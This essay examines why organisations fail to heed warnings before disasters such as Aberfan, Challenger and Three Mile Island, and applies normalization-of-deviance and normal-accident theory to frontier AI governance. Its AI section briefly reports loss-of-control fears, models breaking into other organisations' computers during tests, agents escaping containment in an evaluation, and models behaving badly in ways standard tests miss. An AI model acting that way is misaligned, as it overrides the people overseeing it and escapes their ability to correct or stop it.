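# Why societies fail to learn from man-made disasters, and what this implies for governing AI

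## What man-made disasters, warnings and learning are

A man-made disaster is one caused largely by human decisions, organisations or technology. Governments often respond with a public inquiry, and investigators often find that somebody had given warning and that something very similar had happened before. Such repeats are odd, because inquiries exist to prevent them and hardly anyone involved can have wanted another disaster.

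A small British example shows how stubborn the pattern can be. Vincristine is a cancer drug that doctors must give into a vein, because it can kill if it goes into the spine. Donaldson (2000), in *An organisation with a memory*, a report for Britain's Department of Health, listed the precautions already in place: boxed warnings in three places on the data sheet, and a wrapper on ready-filled syringes with the words "Fatal if given intrathecally", meaning into the spine. Patients went on dying. Nearly all of them were also due to receive a second drug, methotrexate, which does go into the spine, and staff mixed up the two syringes or gave both the same way. A London case in 1997 led to manslaughter charges, which prosecutors later dropped, and to wide press coverage. Another fatal case reached the Committee on Safety of Medicines the next year. Donaldson, England's chief medical officer, then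 named this error as one the health service should eliminate altogether. Less than a year later, in January 2001, staff at a Nottingham hospital made it again. *Not again* (2001), in the *British Medical Journal*, noted that newspapers were counting up to 13 identical cases in 15 years. (The error does seem to have stopped in Britain after that, once hospitals had to follow a fixed procedure for the drug.)

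Fires in tall buildings show the same thing on a larger scale. In July 2009 six people died in a fire at Lakanal House, a block of flats in south London. In June 2017 fire swept through Grenfell Tower, also in London. According to The Independent, the Grenfell inquiry concluded that the first fire had "foreshadowed" the second, and that the London Fire Brigade had understood the lessons of Lakanal House but had not responded to them effectively. The Institute for Government (2019), a London think tank, had already concluded from the inquiry's first report that many of the mistakes had been made before and were repeated despite warnings.

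Cases like these are weaker evidence than they seem. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist of accidents, pointed out that investigators examine only the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. (The remark appears in *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on the British sociologist of that name.) So even if inquiries often find ignored warnings, they cannot show how many other warnings people ignored without harm.

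### The terms

Research on man-made disasters owes much to Turner, whose book *Man-Made Disasters* appeared in 1978. In a passage the retrospective quotes, he sets them apart as a class because one person's mistake rarely does harm on that scale unless the person has time and access to the resources of a large organisation. The disasters Turner studied had been building up for years before anything visibly went wrong.

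The term also covers the failure to prepare for a natural hazard. People don't cause earthquakes, but they decide where to put a reactor and how high to build its sea wall. Pandemics belong here for the same reason. Most begin when a virus passes from animals to people, but people decide what to stockpile, how to monitor for disease and how quickly officials respond. *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), a commentary from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, uses Covid-19 as an example: there were early signs, but key governments hesitated, partly because they did not yet know how the virus spread or which policies would work. Some outbreaks start in laboratories. The smallpox that killed a woman in Birmingham in 1978 came from a university laboratory, and a small SARS outbreak in Beijing in 2004 started with infected researchers at a virology institute.

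A warning is information, available before a disaster, that pointed to it. It may be a report, a test result, an earlier accident or an expert's statement, even if it was not emphatic or never reached the people who could act on it. A false alarm is information that pointed to a harm that would not have occurred even if nobody had acted. Telling the two apart is much easier once the outcome is known, and people then tend to overestimate how foreseeable that outcome was, which is called hindsight bias.

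A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not. *Complex learning* (Choularton, 2001) gives an example from aviation. In May 1979 a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 lost an engine on take-off from Chicago. The engine tore out systems on the left wing as it came off, and the slats there (panels that help the wing produce lift at low speed) retracted. The alarms that should have alerted the crew also failed, and 273 people died. A similar accident had happened in Pakistan in 1977, and the same problem appeared again on flights out of Washington in 1981 and Miami in 1982. McDonnell Douglas eventually installed a device to prevent the fatal combination. The device cost a few thousand dollars and took a few hours to fit.

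Learning means a lasting change in practice or rules that makes a repeat less likely. A lesson in a report counts as learning only when somebody acts differently because of it. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidelines from a European association of safety and reliability specialists, states that "Analysis is not learning." Under the guidelines, learning requires both understanding and action, since new habits without a new understanding tend not to last when circumstances change.

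Learning can also be shallow or deep. Organisational theorists call it single-loop learning when people correct an error but keep their assumptions, and double-loop learning when they question the assumptions too. Choularton gives the example of the *Exxon Valdez*, an oil tanker that hit a reef in Alaska in 1989 and spilled 10.8 million gallons of oil. Putting a warning buoy over the reef would have been single-loop learning. It would have protected ships from that reef, but the next spill will probably happen somewhere else. Double-loop learning would have meant asking why the industry had stopped using tugs to guide tankers out of Prince William Sound and had let other safety rules lapse.

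### Where learning can fail

For a warning to prevent a disaster, someone has to notice it, believe it and act on it. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, divides the problem in much the same way, asking why organisations struggle to "detect, recognize and act on" the signs that accumulate beforehand. Each step can fail even when people are capable of the other two.

Sometimes nobody is looking for a danger. In 1988 a graduate student accidentally released a self-copying program, the Morris worm, which halted about a tenth of the early internet within a day. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, no agency was monitoring for such an event because no one had thought it plausible. Sometimes people know about a weakness but don't believe it will cause harm. McDonnell Douglas knew about the DC-10's weakness before any of the accidents, according to Choularton, but put the chance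 of its causing one at one in a billion. And people may notice a danger and believe in it, but still not act, or lack the power to. Scientists had broadly agreed that it was too early to edit the genes of human embryos meant for birth, but no binding rule enforced the agreement, and in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced that he had done it. China made the practice a crime only afterwards.

The vincristine deaths fit this last step best, although nobody decided to run the risk. Donaldson reconstructs the death of a boy in 1997. The hospital's cancer ward had no free bed, so the boy went to a general ward, where no specialist cancer nurse was available. His notes also went missing. The warning on the label was clear, but the people and arrangements needed to act on it were not in place.

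After a disaster or near miss, someone has to record the lesson, others have to adopt it, and then the organisation has to keep it. Recording fails when staff do not report what happened. ESReDA lists the usual reasons, including fear of blame and bonuses for accident-free days, which give staff a financial reason not to report accidents. In 2000 the British health service's records were so patchy that Donaldson could only estimate how often its care harmed patients, at around 850,000 events a year within a range of 300,000 to 1.4 million. An investigation can also reach the wrong answer. A journal article from RICS, the British surveyors' institution, recalls that critics faulted the official inquiry into Ronan Point, a London tower block that partly collapsed in 1968, and that engineers who later dismantled the building proved the critics right.

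Getting recommendations adopted is a separate problem, and in Britain it is partly a legal one. The House of Lords' *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations*, a notice from a committee that studied public inquiries, explains that a government has no obligation to act on an inquiry's recommendations, or even to give reasons for refusing. If it accepts a recommendation, nobody systematically checks whether it carries it out. The inquiry cannot check, because it ceases to exist on the day it reports. The House of Lords' *Lords committee calls for major overhaul of public inquiries* (2024) records that in September 2024 the committee proposed that Parliament set up a permanent committee to do this. Accepted recommendations can take years to carry out. The UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026) on Grenfell still refers to outstanding recommendations from the inquiry's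 first phase, which reported in 2019.

Organisations also forget lessons. The inquiry into the 1973 Summerland fire, at a leisure centre on the Isle of Man, found that locked exits had added to the deaths. RICS observes that there are still reports of locked fire escapes in public buildings, although the law now forbids them. ESReDA's guidelines quote an explanation from the safety writer Trevor Kletz: "Organizations have no memory. Only people have memory and they move on." This is an overstatement, as the guidelines go on to argue, because an organisation can build a lesson into its equipment, design rules or procedures, where it may outlast the people who learned it.

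Learning fails if any one step fails, so two people who both complain that "nobody learned anything" may be describing different faults. The London Fire Brigade already knew the lessons of Lakanal House, so better sensors would not have helped it. A tougher law on implementing recommendations would not have helped anyone foresee the Morris worm.

### The failure of hindsight

Turner called the trouble before a disaster a failure of foresight. Brian Toft, a British safety researcher who had published with him, adapted the phrase in *The Failure of Hindsight* (1992). Toft was disturbed that people had often known the cause of a disaster beforehand and done little or nothing to prevent it from happening, or from happening again. This failure to use what hindsight teaches is different from hindsight bias, which distorts how people judge the past. Toft later investigated an example, the Nottingham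 vincristine death. *External Inquiry into the adverse incident that occurred at Queen's Medical Centre* (2001) traced the death to a failure of the hospital's whole system, technical and social, rather than to one careless doctor.

Toft wanted organisations to reach what he called "active foresight". In *General organisational learning*, Toft and Reynolds (2005) define this as foreseeing the possible causes of a disaster and acting to remove them or reduce the risk. They list "organisational isomorphism" among the things that help or hinder it, meaning the similarities between organisations that make one liable to the same accidents as another.

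That likeness matters because learning from someone else's accident is harder than learning from one's own. People remember what hurt them, but a lesson from elsewhere comes as a written account with much of its context missing. ESReDA notes that readers have to translate it into the terms of their own workplace before they can use it. Airlines, nuclear operators and chemical firms keep shared databases of accidents to help with this. Lessons can also pass between quite distant fields. The American board that investigates chemical accidents adopted the method that investigators had developed after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. The vincristine error probably lasted so long partly because a single hospital might see it only once in a generation, so the earlier deaths had nearly always happened elsewhere. Organisations can also fail to learn from their own accidents, as the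 London Fire Brigade did after the fire at Lakanal House.

### Why the question now arises for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the current models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The same general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. An AI agent is a system built on such a model that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code terminal. An agent can carry out a mistake itself, whereas a person decides whether to act on a chatbot's wrong answer.

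People who warn about AI fear misuse, accidents and loss of control. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives examples of misuse ranging from cyberattacks to someone creating and spreading a disease that kills most of the world's population. In an accident, a system does serious harm through an error. Loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims of their own and people can no longer correct or stop them, gets the most attention. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards. Weeks earlier, several companies had disclosed that their models broke into other organisations'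 computers during tests.

Those who warn about AI ask governments for different things. The GW Regulatory Studies Center wants early investment in monitoring, deliberate attempts to make models misbehave before others do, and regulators with the authority to intervene before a limit is crossed. Amodei wants the industry to slow down and has set out a plan for companies and governments. Others commonly ask for independent tests before release, compulsory incident reporting and agreements between countries. Some campaigners want a halt to the most advanced work.

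Experts disagree about how large the danger is. Some think a catastrophe is possible within years, while others find the scenarios far-fetched or worry more about harms AI already causes. Even the recent break-ins can be interpreted in more than one way, because people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, according to ABC News.

There are five competing views on why societies have so often failed to heed warnings, and whether to expect them to heed such warnings as these depends on which view is right. The first is that organisations explain warnings away. The second is that some accidents cannot be foreseen because they arise from the structure of complex systems. The third is that those who profit from a hazard delay action against it, and the fourth is that voters and governments neglect prevention. The fifth, held by sceptics of these explanations, is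 that warnings look clear only afterwards and that trial and error works better than its critics admit. People who hold these views disagree about whether anyone can tell a true warning from a false alarm in advance, and about whether disasters lead to lasting improvement. For AI, they also disagree about whether there will be time to learn from accidents before one is too large to recover from.

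## The view that organisations explain warnings away

Some sociologists hold that people in organisations often have information that points to a disaster but interpret it through beliefs that make it look harmless. They can do this without being lazy or dishonest. Barry Turner came to this view by reading British inquiry reports. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compared three disasters: the slide of a coal tip at Aberfan in 1966, a collision between a train and a heavy road transporter at Hixon in 1968, and the Summerland fire. For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he drew on inquiries from an eleven-year period.

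### Turner's stages

Turner divided the course of a disaster into six stages. At the start, people hold accepted beliefs about what is dangerous and follow rules that match them. During the incubation period, events that contradict these beliefs accumulate, but people miss or misread them. Then a precipitating event reveals how wrong the beliefs were, and the onset of the disaster follows immediately. During rescue and salvage, people make hurried first changes to their understanding. In the last stage, cultural readjustment, an inquiry reports and people revise their beliefs and rules to fit what happened.

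*Barry Turner* lists four sets of reasons Turner gave for why people miss signals during the incubation period. One is rigid belief. People inside an organisation dismiss complaints from outsiders, or concentrate on a "decoy", a visible problem that hides a bigger one. Another is that information in a complicated situation is scattered and full of noise. Safety rules may also be out of date or little known, so nobody notices when people break them. Finally, people are reluctant to fear the worst, so they play down a danger even as it emerges. Turner thought organising itself caused some of this blindness, because people can coordinate their decisions only if they share a view of what to ignore.

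"Outsiders" can include an organisation's own staff. Tombs (1990), writing about the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, argued that managers treated workers without formal authority as having no legitimate voice on safety.

Turner's incubation period covers only events that people failed to see or misunderstood, so his claim is narrower than the common complaint that "they ignored the warnings". If people recognised a warning and the only failure was that they responded poorly, he was inclined to call the result an accident rather than a disaster.

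### Aberfan

The National Coal Board, which ran Britain's state-owned mines, heaped waste from the local colliery in tips on the mountainside above Aberfan, a mining village in south Wales. Hardly anyone thought of the tips as a hazard. The Board had no policy on tipping and no law covered tip safety, according to Hansard (1967), the record of the House of Commons debate on the disaster. The mines inspectors had not noticed the danger either, according to Times Higher Education's *How close were you to your dead child?*, and the eventual disaster did not count as a reportable accident under the relevant act.

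The incubation period lasted for decades. In December 1939 about 180,000 tons of waste slid down a hillside at Cilfynydd, five miles from Aberfan, and buried a main road. An engineer then wrote a memorandum on why tips slide. The inquiry later thought that following it would probably have prevented the disaster, but *Aberfan* (Petley, 2016) recounts that the memorandum stayed in a drawer until 1965. In 1944 a tip at Aberfan slid about 500 metres. A second tip there slipped some time between 1947 and 1951. Tip 7, which later destroyed the school, slid in 1963.

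Outsiders complained repeatedly and in writing. In 1963 the deputy borough engineer wrote a series of letters headed "Danger from coal slurry being tipped at the rear of the Pantglas Schools". In 1964 a local councillor warned that the whole school was at risk if the tip moved. The Board usually answered that it had experts on the matter. The council accepted this, and one alderman told the inquiry that as a layman he could not argue with an official who knew so much more about the pits.

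The slurry in those letters, the wet, fine waste left over from washing coal, seems to have been a decoy in Turner's sense. The Board classed the 1963 slip as a "slurry run", cut back the tipping of slurry and later stopped it. In May 1965 one of its engineers reported that the tip "remains stable", according to the encyclopaedia article *Aberfan disaster*. But at the inquiry the Board's own expert witness agreed that an aerial photograph from the time showed that a large volume of the tip itself had rotated and slipped, which was quite different from a slurry run. Any proper investigation would have found this. The Board had acted on the complaints but dealt with the wrong problem. In the six months before the disaster, the foot of the tip crept forward by 20 to 30 feet, which two local men could judge from a dead tree on the mountainside.

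Heavy rain triggered the disaster by filling the tip with water. On 21 October 1966 the tip slid onto Pantglas Junior School and a row of houses, killing 116 children and 28 adults.

The Board continued to explain the danger away after the disaster. The British Academy's *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath* records that the Board's chairman, Lord Robens, blamed a spring under the tip that he said was unknown, although villagers had known about it all their lives. The Board's lawyers blamed an unusual coincidence of geological factors. On the 65th day of the inquiry, another of the Board's experts conceded that the only exceptional thing about the mountain was that anyone had tipped waste on it.

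In the readjustment that followed, the Board inspected all its tips and found that several might be unstable. It also accepted that tips were engineering structures and needed site investigations like any other, and the government prepared a law. The inquiry blamed the Board but described those responsible as "Not villains but decent men", as quoted in a UK government summary.

Turner built his stages partly from Aberfan, so their close fit with the case doesn't test them. One MP raised a rival explanation in the Commons, asking whether the Board had carried on tipping there because it had little other land to tip on and feared that the pit would close. The inquiry had looked into this and had not found enough evidence for it.

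### Challenger and Columbia

At Aberfan the people in charge misread what was happening. With the space shuttle *Challenger*, engineers had measured and recorded the damage, but the launch still went ahead. Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, set out to explain why in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

The shuttle took off using two solid-fuel rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between segments against hot gas. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. When engineers found that gas had eroded one, they analysed the damage, concluded that the seal still had a safety margin and recorded the erosion as an acceptable risk. The shuttle flew again and returned safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement. The next time they found erosion, they could compare it with what they had already accepted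 rather than with the original design. The standard shifted gradually even though everyone followed procedure, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance.

On the night of 27 January 1986, Thiokol engineers argued in an emergency teleconference against launching *Challenger* the next morning, because the forecast was below freezing and they feared the seals could fail. NASA's rule had been that someone must show a launch was safe. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the burden of proof had reversed by that night, and the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe. They could not, and managers at Thiokol and NASA overruled them. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

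Vaughan argued that the *Challenger* managers were competent people who sincerely believed the launch was safe, because years of official paperwork had led them to that conclusion. She rejected the "amoral calculator" explanation, which would make the disaster a case of misconduct by managers who knowingly broke a safety rule because they expected to gain more than they risked. Heavier penalties might deter that kind of manager, but they would do little to deter one who believes the decision is safe.

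The two explanations are hard to separate, because NASA was behind schedule and everyone involved knew it. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from older disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) stress that pressure at both NASA and Thiokol kept the engineers' warnings from deciding the matter. Vaughan would agree that there was pressure, but she argues that it had already shaped what the managers regarded as normal, so they did not experience the decision as trading safety for time.

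After 1986 NASA redesigned the joint and set up a new safety office. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, and another seven astronauts died. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and broken a hole in the left wing. The design did not allow for foam loss either, but it had happened on earlier flights and the shuttle had always returned, so managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing. Managers did not obtain the images, and the engineers had to prove there was a danger before anyone would help them look for it.

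The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported later that year that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the *Challenger* disaster. NASA had achieved single-loop but not double-loop learning, because it had corrected the seal but still treated past survival as evidence of safety. This finding is probably the best evidence for Vaughan's account, since she had published it seven years earlier. However, it is not fully independent, because the investigators knew her work and she helped them with the report.

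### The near-miss experiments

Anyone who studies *Challenger* knows how it ended, which makes it hard to tell how much the earlier safe flights reassured people. Experiments avoid this problem because a researcher can tell one group about a near miss, not tell another, and compare what the two groups do.

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) separated the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. In one experiment, both groups saw data about failures, but only one also got a paragraph about near misses. Dillon and Tinsley argued that people count a near miss as a success and so feel safer, even when chance alone prevented a failure.

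Later studies tested how people respond to more familiar dangers. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used scenarios that included an approaching hurricane, a cruise and an oil rig in the path of a storm. They counted an event as a near miss only if the good outcome depended on chance, so a crew's last-minute rescue would not qualify. People who saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risks.

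Expertise may not protect against this. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace safety specialists, describes safety professionals as nearly alone in routinely seeing near misses as warnings before a disaster happens. But another study by the same three researchers, summarised in Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, found that people who had been through a near miss with a flood or a possible hurricane took fewer precautions, whether they were professional risk experts or members of the general public.

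In *How near misses influence disaster decision-making*, Robin Dillon-Merrill explains that the effect also depends on the kind of near miss. People relax when they see a disaster that did not happen, but become more careful when they see one that almost did. An eroded O-ring could have been seen either way, since it had held, which suggested a robust seal, but had also burned, which suggested the seal was close to failing.

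Safe flights are some evidence of safety, because each one makes a very high failure rate less likely. Barkett and colleagues therefore go too far when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. But a short record can exclude only very high failure rates. The shuttle had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last flight. If the true chance of disaster had been 12 per cent per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights would have been 0.88 to the power of 24, or about one in twenty. So the record could just about exclude a risk of 12 per cent, but not lower risks that would still be unacceptable for an aircraft.

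These experiments support the view that near misses reassure people, without relying on disasters chosen in hindsight. They are weaker evidence about organisations, because a participant deciding whether to leave home before an imaginary hurricane has nobody to consult and nothing to lose. NASA had engineers, records and formal reviews, which should have corrected an individual's false sense of safety, but Vaughan claims that they reinforced it.

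### The Boeing 737 MAX and AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms from this research are at work in the companies that build frontier AI. Production pressure makes safety work look like delay. Past success gives false assurance. The division of labour and the chain of command keep information from those who need it without anyone hiding it, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Independent oversight weakens as regulators and companies grow used to working together.

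They use the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island to illustrate secrecy and the Boeing 737 MAX to illustrate oversight. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had wanted to compete quickly with a new Airbus, so it put larger engines on an existing design. This changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by itself. The software was originally meant to act only in rare conditions, but during development Boeing gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable at the time. In both crashes a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not overcome it.

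The Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to check all this. But Boeing's own employees, acting as the agency's authorised representatives, did much of the safety analysis, and a congressional investigation found that the agency's managers had overruled agency engineers who raised concerns. Past success also played a part. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that the system's good record on a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence, although the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not hear about.

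The evidence that this view applies to AI is strongest for oversight. AI companies publish policies that state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they will then apply. Under these policies, the same company sets the threshold, runs the test and decides what to do about the result. Barkett and colleagues compare this with Boeing's self-certification. The comparison is partly fair, but aviation had a regulator with the legal power to ground aircraft, and that regulator had handed over part of its work. AI developers have mostly never had to get a model certified before release. The problem in AI is therefore more a lack of oversight than an erosion of it, which may be worse.

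Some of the evidence for structural secrecy comes from several safety researchers who have left OpenAI and criticised it in public. Jan Leike, who led its work on keeping advanced AI under human control, did so in 2024, and William Saunders testified to a Senate committee the same year. These accounts are first-hand, but they come from people unhappy enough to leave, and colleagues who stayed may have seen things differently. Barkett and colleagues are right to say only that safety concerns "may not reach or influence deployment decisions", because they don't trace a particular warning through a particular company and show where it got lost.

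Evidence supports part of the argument about false assurance. Researchers have shown that AI models can do well on standard tests and still behave badly in ways those tests weren't designed to detect, and OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 describes agents that escaped containment during an evaluation. Neither shows that a company relaxed because its previous model had caused no catastrophe, so that part of the argument rests on the analogy with the shuttle.

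Production pressure is the least well supported of the four as a finding about AI companies, though it is the easiest to believe. The companies do compete, and both the American and the Chinese governments have published documents that treat AI as a matter of national power. But Barkett and colleagues also claim that the burden of proof has shifted in a way "structurally identical" to what happened at NASA. Three of the four works they cite for this appeared between 2014 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed, and one of those is a theoretical model of an AI race. There is a record of who said what on the night before the *Challenger* launch. Supporting the same claim about AI would require comparable records of a decision to release a model.

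### The lessons of Kroll and colleagues

Kroll and colleagues cover more disasters and organise them under six "unlearned lessons". Organisations perceive risk poorly, reward growth over safety, are always in a rush and discourage bad news. They also assume that safe components make a safe system, and they push responsibility down to operators and users.

Kroll and colleagues take their example of bad news from Silicon Valley Bank, an American bank that collapsed in 2023. Its risk department ran a stress test, which showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings, and then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. This seems a very literal case of explaining a warning away, although Kroll and colleagues point out that the bank's appetite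 for short-term profit was also involved.

Their evidence on AI is uneven too. Some of it concerns specific, documented systems, such as a program that American hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. The program used past spending as a measure of illness, and because less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, it underestimated how ill Black patients were. The developers had been worried about bias and still missed this. Other claims, such as that safety reviewers at AI companies lack a veto, appear in a summary table without a named company.

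Unlike many people who warn about AI, Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself. They think talk of hypothetical future systems distracts from harms that arise in real organisations. Barkett and colleagues, by contrast, worry about a failure too large to recover from. Research on organisational drift doesn't settle this disagreement, because it concerns how people treat warnings, not how much damage a technology can do.

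The paper is most useful on dissent. Many organisations invite criticism, and engineers did get to speak on the eve of the *Challenger* launch. Kroll and colleagues conclude that permission to object is not enough. Experiments on group decisions suggest that appointing a devil's advocate has little effect when the rest of the group knows the objections are just an exercise. Critics need information, independence, protection from retaliation and some real power over the decision.

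Large internet companies have a working example, called an error budget. Managers agree in advance how much a service may fail, and if it exceeds that limit, engineers can hold back new features. Senior managers can usually override this, but the company deliberately makes doing so awkward and requires a written review. People therefore argue about how much failure is acceptable before anyone has a launch to defend. But an internet company loses money when its service fails, so it has its own reasons to keep to the limit. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a firm's interests, the pressure has to come from outside it.

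### How often drift ends in disaster

Investigators studied *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because they ended badly, so Perrow's objection to inquiries applies here too. Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases show how the mechanisms operate, "not how often they end in failure".

They also cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found signs of the normalization of deviance in all five industries. They take this as evidence that drift is built into organisations that manage risk under competition. It probably is, but the finding also weakens any prediction of disaster. If drift occurs in every such industry, and most airlines and power stations get through most years without a catastrophe, then most drift must end harmlessly or be corrected in time. Finding the four mechanisms at an AI company would therefore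 be a reason to look more closely, but we could infer little from it about how likely a disaster is.

Drift should be harder to notice in AI than in these industries. An engineer can take out an O-ring and measure the damage, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning. On the other hand, AI companies employ many people whose job is to worry about such things, and Barkett and colleagues admit that these companies are far more aware of the danger than NASA or Boeing were. They reply that awareness does not help while the incentives and reporting lines stay the same, though they acknowledge that this is hard to verify.

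One proposed way to tell whether a company is learning or drifting is to examine the revisions to its published safety policies, since the old versions remain available. The revisions should follow new information about safety if the company is learning, but follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if it is drifting. The test is good in principle because it doesn't require a disaster, but nobody appears to have carried it out for the whole set of companies. It may also be difficult to apply, because a rival's new model is often both a competitive threat and new information about what AI can do.

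## The view that some accidents cannot be foreseen

Turner and Vaughan both studied disasters that had warning signs. Charles Perrow, by contrast, argued that in some systems small faults will eventually combine to cause an accident that nobody could have foreseen, however well people run the system. He called these normal accidents. According to John Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), "normal" here means inevitable rather than common, and Perrow did not count *Challenger* or Chernobyl as normal accidents.

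### Complexity and coupling

Perrow calls a system interactively complex if its parts can affect each other outside the intended sequence, in ways that operators neither expect nor easily see. A system is tightly coupled if it has no slack, so that one event sets off the next quickly and automatically and people have little chance to step in. A system can have one property without the other. In Downer's example, a university is complex but loosely coupled, because the failure of the sociology department will not bring down physics. An assembly line is tightly coupled, since a fault at one point stops all of it, but its parts interact in an order that everyone knows. Perrow expected normal accidents in systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants and large aircraft, because their problems are hard to understand and spread before operators have time to work them out.

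The two properties also call for opposite kinds of management. Operators facing a puzzling fault need freedom to improvise, but a tightly coupled system needs everyone to follow a central plan. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which applies the theory to AI, concludes that large organisations will always be prone to normal accidents because they cannot be both centralised and decentralised.

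### Three Mile Island

Perrow's main example was the accident on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. One loop of water carried heat away from the reactor's radioactive core, and a second used that heat to make steam for the turbine. Workers had been using the plant's instrument air to clear a blocked line. According to IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, water got past a faulty valve into the air supply. Several instruments failed, the pumps feeding the second loop stopped, and the turbine shut down.

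Backup pumps started, but closed valves blocked their pipes, and a tag hanging from a switch covered the light that would have shown this to the operators. Pressure rose in the first loop. A relief valve opened to release it, and the reactor shut itself down, although radioactive decay went on producing about 6 per cent of the normal heat. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped, while a light in the control room indicated that the valve had shut. Emergency pumps began to force in more water. But the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the first loop at the right pressure, seemed about to fill completely. Operators had learned to avoid this, so they throttled the pumps back. The core overheated and partly melted.

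The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, blamed the operators. Perrow answered, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

Much of the equipment that failed was there for safety. The relief valve kept the reactor from bursting, but it also added a way for coolant to escape. Perrow thought this was a general problem with safeguards, because each one is another part that can fail and interact with other parts. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where part of the core melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant.

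Yet Perrow's own paper, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), describes warnings that came before the accident. In September 1977 a relief valve failed in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators made the same mistake with the emergency pumps. The plant was running at only about 9 per cent of capacity, and they found the fault before it damaged the core. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer then wrote a memo suggesting that the firm warn every plant with this equipment. The memo moved slowly through the company until a colleague asked a manager about it at the water cooler, got a vague answer and did not pursue it. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at another utility, had separately written a report describing much of the sequence, which reached the American nuclear regulator sixteen months before the Three Mile Island accident.

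Perrow did not think this made the accident avoidable. The manager said he had given the memo a low priority, which Perrow thought looked wrong only in retrospect. Power companies were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports a year on events that might affect safety, and nobody had a workable way to analyse them. This is a fair defence of whoever filed away Michelson's report, but a weaker defence of the response to Davis-Besse. Davis-Besse was a real event in a reactor of the same make, and the engineers were asking only for a letter, which the firm sent out quickly after Three Mile Island. An article from the American Nuclear Society traces the accident to two small omissions in the original design and safety analysis, and concludes that correcting either would have prevented it. Among other things, nobody had told the relief valve's manufacturer that safety depended on the valve being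 able to close again.

So this particular accident was probably preventable, which leaves only Perrow's claim that a different one would have happened instead. He counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear power before Three Mile Island, and expected about sixteen more in the next five years. "Near accidents" is too loose a category to check this forecast properly, but no American power reactor has had a core melt since Three Mile Island, perhaps partly because of the reforms that followed.

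### Sagan on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, applied the theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Nuclear weapons seemed a hard case for the theory, since the United States had kept thousands of them for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan searched the records for close calls and found many, some of which the safeguards had caused. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a military centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm had been wired wrongly and sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

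The usual argument for redundancy assumes that safeguards fail independently. If one alarm misses an attack one time in a hundred, two independent alarms should both miss it only one time in ten thousand. Sagan argued that safeguards often don't fail independently. A single cause can disable both alarms, or one can set off the other. People may also check less carefully when they know somebody else will check too, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

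Sagan also doubted that the armed forces learned much from close calls. People who report one may get the blame for it, so their reports leave things out. Commanders have a reason to present it as proof that the safeguards worked, and secrecy keeps the details from outsiders who might disagree. Budgets and careers depend on the official explanation, so it tends to suit the people in charge. This part of his argument would apply even to accidents that anyone could have foreseen. The weakness in his evidence is that none of the close calls ended in a nuclear explosion, so a defender of the safeguards can still claim that they worked.

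### Epistemic accidents

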